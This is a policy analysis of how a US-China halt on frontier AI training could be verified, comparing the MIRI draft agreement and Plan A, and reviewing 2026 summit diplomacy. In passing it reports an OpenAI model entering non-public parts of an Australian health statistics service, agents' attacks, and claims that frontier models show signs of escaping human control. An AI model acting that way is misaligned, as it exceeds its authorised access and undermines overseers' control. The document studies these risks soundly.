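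Large sites are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Satellites can photograph such sites without the owner's help, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one check among several. According to Finke, the fastest gigawatt-scale site now planned will take 12 months to build, so a satellite would have many chances to photograph it.

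A side that wanted to cheat would therefore avoid large sites. Developers are getting better at training one model across several distant data centres, and 20 hidden clusters of 5,000 chips might eventually match a single cluster of 100,000. Even if this cost 30 per cent more, as Scher and Thiergart suppose, a government could easily afford it.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

During a halt, companies would keep running their existing models for customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. This is difficult because both use the same basic arithmetic. Switching off the chips would rule out training on them, but it would also end service to customers.

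One fairly simple method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must keep exchanging gradients, the very large sets of numbers used to update each copy of the model, while a chip serving a chatbot sends out only text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But the limits would hamper models that produce images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat them.

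Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. A company would record what its chips did, including snapshots of any model in training. Inspectors would pick short stretches of that record, rerun them in a data centre both countries trusted, and compare the results. They would then add up the chip-hours they had confirmed and check whether the unconfirmed ones were enough for a forbidden run. This total can be hard to calculate, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A company might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat could hide work in the difference.

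Measuring a data centre's power use would be less intrusive, but a cheat might make training look like ordinary service by running it 20 per cent slower. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once, recording the pattern of power use while approved work ran, and returning if the pattern changed.

The most ambitious idea is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip was doing or refuse to let it do certain things. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to prepare:

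| Method | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and chip counts | where the declared chips are | under 1 year |
| Satellite images | large new sites | under 1 year |
| Limits on connections | chips cannot join a large training run | under 1 year |
| Patterns of power and network use | chips are still doing approved work | under 2 years |
| Signals that locate chips | roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
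| Repeating samples of work | the declared work really happened | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors | what each chip is doing | 2–5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building security into chips and still expected it to take two to five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks the monitoring equipment for its own plan could be ready in one to two years.

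Governments in a hurry could make up for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. If inspectors can read all the code on a cluster, they don't need a special device to determine what the cluster is doing. But they would also see some of the other country's most valuable secrets, which is the problem that made Cold War inspections so hard to agree on.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, because a new training method may begin as a few lines of mathematics. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview them, protect and reward whistleblowers, and watch for well-known researchers who disappear from public life. A secret project of any size would stay hidden only if all its staff kept quiet.

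### The MIRI draft

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. Other countries would join later.

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared site. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Either country could ask for a challenge inspection of a site it suspected, but the council would have to approve the inspection.

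A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and data. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

The draft sets a lower ceiling, 10²³ operations, for further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main ceiling. Many are open-weight, so no government can recall them, but governments can use the lower ceiling to stop companies from improving them much.

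The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could break the rules, but only slowly.

If a country cheated, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement and that sensitive information might leak. They think the danger of superintelligence justifies both.

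### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes controlling the pace of AI development before pausing it. In the late 2020s the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each country could audit. Companies would keep developing AI under a limit that both governments raised at the same time. When AI reached the level of the best human experts, around 2035, development would pause for about five years while researchers used those systems to help work out how to make stronger ones safe.

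The project's Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small companies' servers. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

Plan A would also make companies publish in real time what happens in their frontier training centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo thinks this is safer than relying on auditors. A company audited once a month could cheat between visits, and a few officials might not recognise a dangerous experiment described as safety research, but rival companies probably would.

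| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | stops at once, perhaps for decades | continues under a shared ceiling, then pauses from 2035 to 2040 |
| Chips to monitor | every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | about 99% of relevant compute |
| Frontier research | largely forbidden | published |
| If a country cheats | sanctions, then disruption | destruction of data centres built since the deal |

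Neither plan is likely to happen soon. Even the AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

### How far could a secret project get?

The AI Futures Project wrote a detailed scenario in which China's Communist Party cheats by smuggling chips into a site beneath a hydroelectric power station and training AI there. To win, the secret project would have to stay hidden and advance fast enough to matter. The group puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent in that scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worth the risk.

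The estimate depends mostly on how much compute the cheats would have. In the scenario, they have about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million, about half of which go to AI research. The secret project therefore has 0.5 per cent as much compute as everyone else's research. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would move at about 7 per cent of full speed and need 14 years for one year's progress. But the AI Futures Project thinks a well-run effort might get as much as 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. On the same assumption, one year's progress would take six years.

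A secret project is also more dangerous during a halt than during pacing, because the declared projects stand still. In the five-year pause, a project moving at 7 per cent of full speed would gain about four months, and one with 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would gain ten months. In a 20-year halt, the slower project would gain 17 months. MIRI's long halt would therefore need tighter control of chips than Plan A's pause, and it does set a much lower limit on unmonitored clusters.

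Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could move much faster than this and reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the declared projects could do it in a few months with theirs, so the world would already be in great danger without an agreement. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make an agreement easier to enforce, because inspectors may miss a secret project that needs so little compute.

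### What efficient Chinese models change

Both plans assume that frontier AI needs a lot of compute, and Chinese companies have weakened that assumption. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, matched Grok 4 with perhaps 1 per cent of the computation. The table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take under Scher and colleagues' somewhat optimistic assumption about chip efficiency.

| Training run | Operations | 16 H100s | 5,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
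|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ceiling | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 2 days | 3 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 years | 9 days | 11 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | 3 years | 2 months |

A cluster of 5,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek's training run in nine days and would be hard to detect from its power use. Monitoring only the largest data centres would miss it. MIRI's limit of 16 chips looks extreme compared with today's data centres, but much less so given how few chips DeepSeek's methods need.

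The limits would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's ceiling could match DeepSeek-V3.2 about 15 months after that model's release. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to five after a year and to two a year later. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which MIRI thinks might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

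After the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, a critic objected to the plan's open research. The critic argued that somebody would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict what researchers may share. The project replied that Plan A does try to slow such discoveries, and that most progress under the plan would come from adding compute, which a secret project can't copy. It was open to stricter rules if governments would accept them, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

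Another participant pointed out that keeping such a method secret might not save the agreement either, because if only Washington and Beijing knew of it, each could use it without the other finding out. The only good remedy in either plan is to prevent the method from being discovered in the first place.

Still, the nine-day figure exaggerates what a hidden cluster could achieve. A final training run comes after many experiments, which DeepSeek left out of its published costs. DeepSeek could also learn from stronger American models, but a secret project trying to pass the frontier would have none to learn from. A breakout requires going beyond existing models, so Grok 4's training compute is probably a better guide than DeepSeek's, and 5,000 chips would take three years to supply it. A government could join many small clusters together, but each one would give inspectors another chance to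 find the project.

China also has fewer chips to hide. It has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, an eighth of the world's AI compute, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, though the true figure could be from 1.8 to 4.8 million. To put 500,000 into a secret project, it would have to divert 18 per cent of that from its companies, and somebody would probably notice. If the United States has nine times as much, as Parrack estimates, it could hide the same number by diverting 2 per cent. Inspectors who could account for 98.5 per cent of each country's chips would therefore reassure Washington much more than they would Beijing.

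Scher and Thiergart describe a possible future in which China does most of the checking, because America has about 80 per cent of the chips and a much stronger model. But if China could build an equally strong model with fewer chips, Americans would have good reason to demand the same access in return.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some of China's chips are already missing from any official list. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Court documents and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000.

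If Beijing gathered all 660,000 in one secret project, it would have more than the AI Futures Project assumed in its hypothetical case of cheating. Most of them are probably doing ordinary commercial work, and their share of the world's AI compute will shrink as the world makes more. They would be about 3 per cent of today's total, which ChinaTalk puts at 20 million, but only a third of 1 per cent of the 200 million in Plan A's scenario. If smuggling continued, the share would fall more slowly or not at all.

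Smuggled chips could ruin an agreement even if China meant to keep it. Kokotajlo says Beijing may not know where they all are. It would tell the Americans that it could not account for them, and the Americans would suspect a secret project. He thinks Beijing's ability to find the chips matters more for an agreement than Washington's. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them, because weakly enforced controls encourage people to hide chips.

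Rented chips create a different problem because they are outside China. ChinaTalk's total includes a great deal of compute that Chinese companies use over the internet. An inspector who counted only the chips in China would miss it, and a company could rent through a front. But the owner of a data centre abroad can cut off a customer, while nobody outside China can cut off a smuggled chip. The MIRI draft handles rented chips fairly well because it covers every large cluster in every member country, whoever is using it. Under the draft, countries that refused to join could not buy chips. The hard part would be persuading the places where Chinese companies rent, such as Indonesia, to accept inspectors.

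### Could China gain by signing and cheating?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that its figure of less than 10 per cent misses the point, because slowing America could be a goal in itself. The reader argued that China would then gain by signing Plan A and running a secret project, even if the project never succeeded.

The project has not answered this directly, but its members have addressed parts of it elsewhere. It expects an American slowdown to slow China too, but accepts that China would gain from signing. In its view, China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave China better off, which is one reason to expect Beijing to agree.

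The objection conflates the gain from signing with the gain from cheating. If America slows down, China benefits whether or not it has a secret project. China's declared companies also have to slow down, and China could not easily fake that with nearly all of its chips under monitoring. A secret project adds a small chance of victory, but also a chance of getting caught and losing the agreement.

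The payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −2 for losing and 0 for an agreement) give a rough idea of the trade-off in cheating. Suppose that a secret Chinese project has a 10 per cent chance of success. If it fails unnoticed, China still has the agreement. If the Americans discover it, the race starts again.

| China's chance of winning a race (%) | Value of a race to China | Chance of getting caught that would deter cheating (%) |
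|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.7 | 6 |
| 30 | −1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | −0.5 | 20 |

If China expected to lose a race, even a small chance of discovery would deter it from running a secret project. If it had an even chance of winning, a return to racing would be less of a punishment, so the chance of discovery would have to be more than three times as high as if its chance of winning were 10 per cent. That would still be only 20 per cent, and less if China feared that a race might end in a catastrophe for everyone. The required chance would be higher if the secret project were more likely to succeed, which is why efficient training methods worry the people who design these agreements.

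When an agreement starts could matter more than any of these numbers. Scher and Thiergart expect many of their methods to fail against AI much more capable than today's, because it might break the methods' security or find new ways to make chips. The AI Futures Project considers secret projects far more dangerous if an agreement begins after AI has taken over most AI research, because a hidden team would then start with that AI. An agreement signed before that point could rely on cameras, chip counts and slow cables for its first year or two, but one signed afterwards might need equipment nobody has built yet.

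## How close are Washington and Beijing to an agreement?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI's risks, to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments limits AI development, including the size of the models companies can train, or requires either government to let the other inspect anything.

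### What the September summit produced

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down. On the morning of their White House meeting, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). He added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In public, Xi asked for more, urging safeguards and human control, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports.

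Each government then published its own list of results. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel as the seventh of its eight items. It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

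The lists use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless in a dialogue but would matter in a treaty, which would need one definition of whatever it restricted.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. In talks before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the other side should respond to one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public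 parts of an Australian health statistics service. It is unclear whether Washington would have to alert Beijing if a model did the same to a Chinese ministry.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That still seems right, since a promise to exchange views binds neither government. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, but it cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

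*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months later, but they did not limit their missiles until 1972. An emergency channel can therefore precede an arms agreement by weeks or by years, so it is of little use in predicting how soon one will follow.

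The channel would be more useful during a halt than it is now, because a prompt explanation could keep one side from mistaking a strange event for a breakout and restarting its own AI work. But the receiving government would have to believe the explanation. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

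### Did the November talks take place?

The dialogue had already begun when the leaders announced it. China's Commerce Ministry said officials had held a first session on AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The next session was due in November.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel in those consultations, told an audience in New York that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary had mentioned neither subject. A week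 later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

IANS took the "next exchange" to be the Shenzhen meeting itself, which was held on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted only an hour, and the leaders also raised tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, so they can hardly have compared ways of testing models. It is unclear whether specialists from the two governments met separately.

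Specialist talks on testing would bring a halt closer than anything else on Bessent's list, because a halt would need capability tests that both sides accept.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. His support for minimum guardrails was a small shift from September, when he had been reluctant to accept any new ones.

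The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement first as covering "any military decisions" and then as ruling out autonomy in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small operation. Neither version specifies how much the human has to do, so an officer who approved an AI's plan after ten seconds would still count as involved.

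China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's appeal for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. Beijing may still agree with Bessent. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen agreement, if Bessent described it correctly, extends that principle to other major operations.

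A country could keep this promise and still train stronger models. The promise also makes sense whatever the capability gap, since a government that is years ahead has as much reason as its rival to avoid an accidental war. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

### New chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department filed a rule to keep Chinese companies from getting round its export controls by renting American chips abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an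 exception for customers headquartered in the United States.

The rule took effect on 19 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent's department was therefore drafting limits on China's access to compute while he was arranging the AI dialogue.

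Bessent saw no contradiction in this. In the CNBC interview he said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. In his New York speech he had warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

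Other officials have rejected international limits more directly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Kratsios also said that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control". A mutual halt would need some shared authority over what companies train, which is close to what he ruled out.

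If the chip rule works, China should fall further behind. The United States could then stop alone for longer, but both governments would be less willing to stop together. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits on development, but Bessent presented the controls as protection and did not hint at such an offer.

### What China wants from AI

Chinese policy strongly emphasises getting people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used across the economy, so China could meet them with models some way behind the frontier.

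China's chip purchases may also suggest that Beijing is not desperate to reach general intelligence first. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, although they could get licences for them. A desperate government would presumably want every good chip it could buy. But Bessent attributed the low orders to China building its own chip industry, which a government preparing for a long race might do too.

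Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than the government's AI Plus plan, so the plan doesn't show that nobody in China is racing. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has long said that his aim is general intelligence.

A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would lose relatively little from a halt, because it could keep using existing models. It might lose more from the inspections and chip limits needed to enforce one. It would also be less afraid of coming second in a race to general intelligence, and that fear makes an agreement to halt attractive. China's emphasis on wide use therefore reduces what Beijing would lose from a halt but gives it little reason to seek one.

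Beijing has consistently demanded equal terms. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The September 2026 statement also calls for relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

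A halt that preserved the measured American lead of four to eight months would be hard to reconcile with these principles. Even if the two countries' models were equally capable, an agreement that also froze each country's number of chips would leave the United States with several times as many as China.

Xi's appeals for human control show that Beijing is also concerned about keeping control of AI, regardless of the capability gap. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative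 Chinese outlet.

The essay matters because the party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials. If China's leaders share the essay's view, they have a reason to want a mutual halt whatever the size of the capability gap. But the essay does not set out a negotiating position, and the government could respond to the danger by supervising Chinese companies more closely instead of stopping them.

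### Would Beijing agree to stop?

After the May summit in Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Xi's talk of strategic stability appeared aimed at extending the trade truce, buying China time and heading off new tariffs and export controls. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects distrust to hinder even modest cooperation and suggests that the two countries start by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

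Chinese scholars are more hopeful. Those at Fudan University consider the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and think the May meeting put the subject into "a more pragmatic framework". This supports further talks, but it is far from a prediction of a halt by either country.

Xi's statements and the Qiushi essay are fairly good evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously, but weak evidence that it would accept a halt. Existing verification proposals would have foreign inspectors enter Chinese data centres, and neither of Xinhua's texts on the autumn summits mentions inspections, training limits or chip registers.

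No one has tested what Beijing would accept. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and his officials have not offered China a mutual halt. Those who argue that the US must keep racing assume China would refuse one, while supporters of a treaty hope it would agree. A specific American proposal would tell us more than further speeches, even if China rejected it, because its objections would show whether the obstacle was inspections, the American lead or the halt itself.

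### Why are the two governments talking now?

The bargain argument predicts that close rivals will have more reason to negotiate, and the two governments did start a new dialogue after China's lag had shrunk. Berkowitz writes that the September agreement acknowledges China as serious competition. But the smaller gap explains the dialogue only if American officials believed it had become small enough that they could lose. Two weeks before the summit, Trump said the United States was a year ahead, and in November Bessent still spoke of keeping the lead.

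The earlier history doesn't fit well either. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when China's lag on Epoch AI's index peaked at fourteen months. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November, two months before DeepSeek released R1. A narrow gap wasn't necessary for talks, but it might help explain why they resumed under a president who dislikes international regulation.

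Chinese models can get stronger without catching up to American ones. If both improved at the same rate, the lag would stay the same, but Chinese models would eventually be able to damage American computer systems. Washington would then want a way to exchange warnings with Beijing. Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks suggests that he was worried about their ability to do such damage, which would have concerned him whether the lag was four months or fourteen.

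Recent accidents are a simpler explanation for the incident channel. In September, after the summer's attacks by OpenAI's agents, the United States proposed an alert system for events like these. The accidents probably shaped what the governments chose to build, but they can't explain the whole dialogue, because Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in May.

Trade explains where the talks took place. The first session was part of the trade consultations, China's Commerce Ministry announced it, and the American negotiator was the Treasury secretary. Beijing wants to avoid tariffs and export controls, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If Beijing hoped that talking about AI would protect its access to chips, the November rule clearly ended that hope, yet Xi still met Trump three days later.

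The leaders also needed something to announce at each of their meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They could agree to a dialogue without either side giving anything up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the governments may prefer to begin with easy subjects such as farm trade, which could also help Trump at home after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Chen considers AI and chips much harder.

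| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing gap | Talks turn to mutual limits, and weaken if the gap widens | Talks also took place in 2024 at a wide gap; neither side has publicly proposed limits |
| AI incidents | Officials define an incident and use the channel | The US proposed alerts after the summer's accidents, but the governments have published no threshold |
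| Trade | AI talks depend on tariffs and chips | Trade officials held the first session, but talks survived the chip rule |
| Summit politics | Announcements come at summits and little happens between them | The leaders met three times in seven months and agreed to few details |

Incidents and trade seem to explain more of the record than the narrowing capability gap does, and the summits seem to have set the timetable. The evidence is too thin to rule out any of these explanations, because they could all be partly true and the events came close together. The most useful additional evidence would be private American estimates of the gap from before September. If officials told Trump that the lead was disappearing while he publicly put it at a year, the capability explanation would look much stronger.

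Some public evidence should come sooner. If the chip rule widens the gap and the talks continue, they probably did not depend on a narrow gap. If specialists meet between summits and agree on what counts as an incident, the governments probably want the channel for its own sake.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce to be the main unresolved issues. An agreement on AI development there seems very unlikely, since the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all. The truce may provide a better test of the AI dialogue than the summit. If the truce lapses on 10 January and the dialogue continues, the talks cannot have depended on trade alone.
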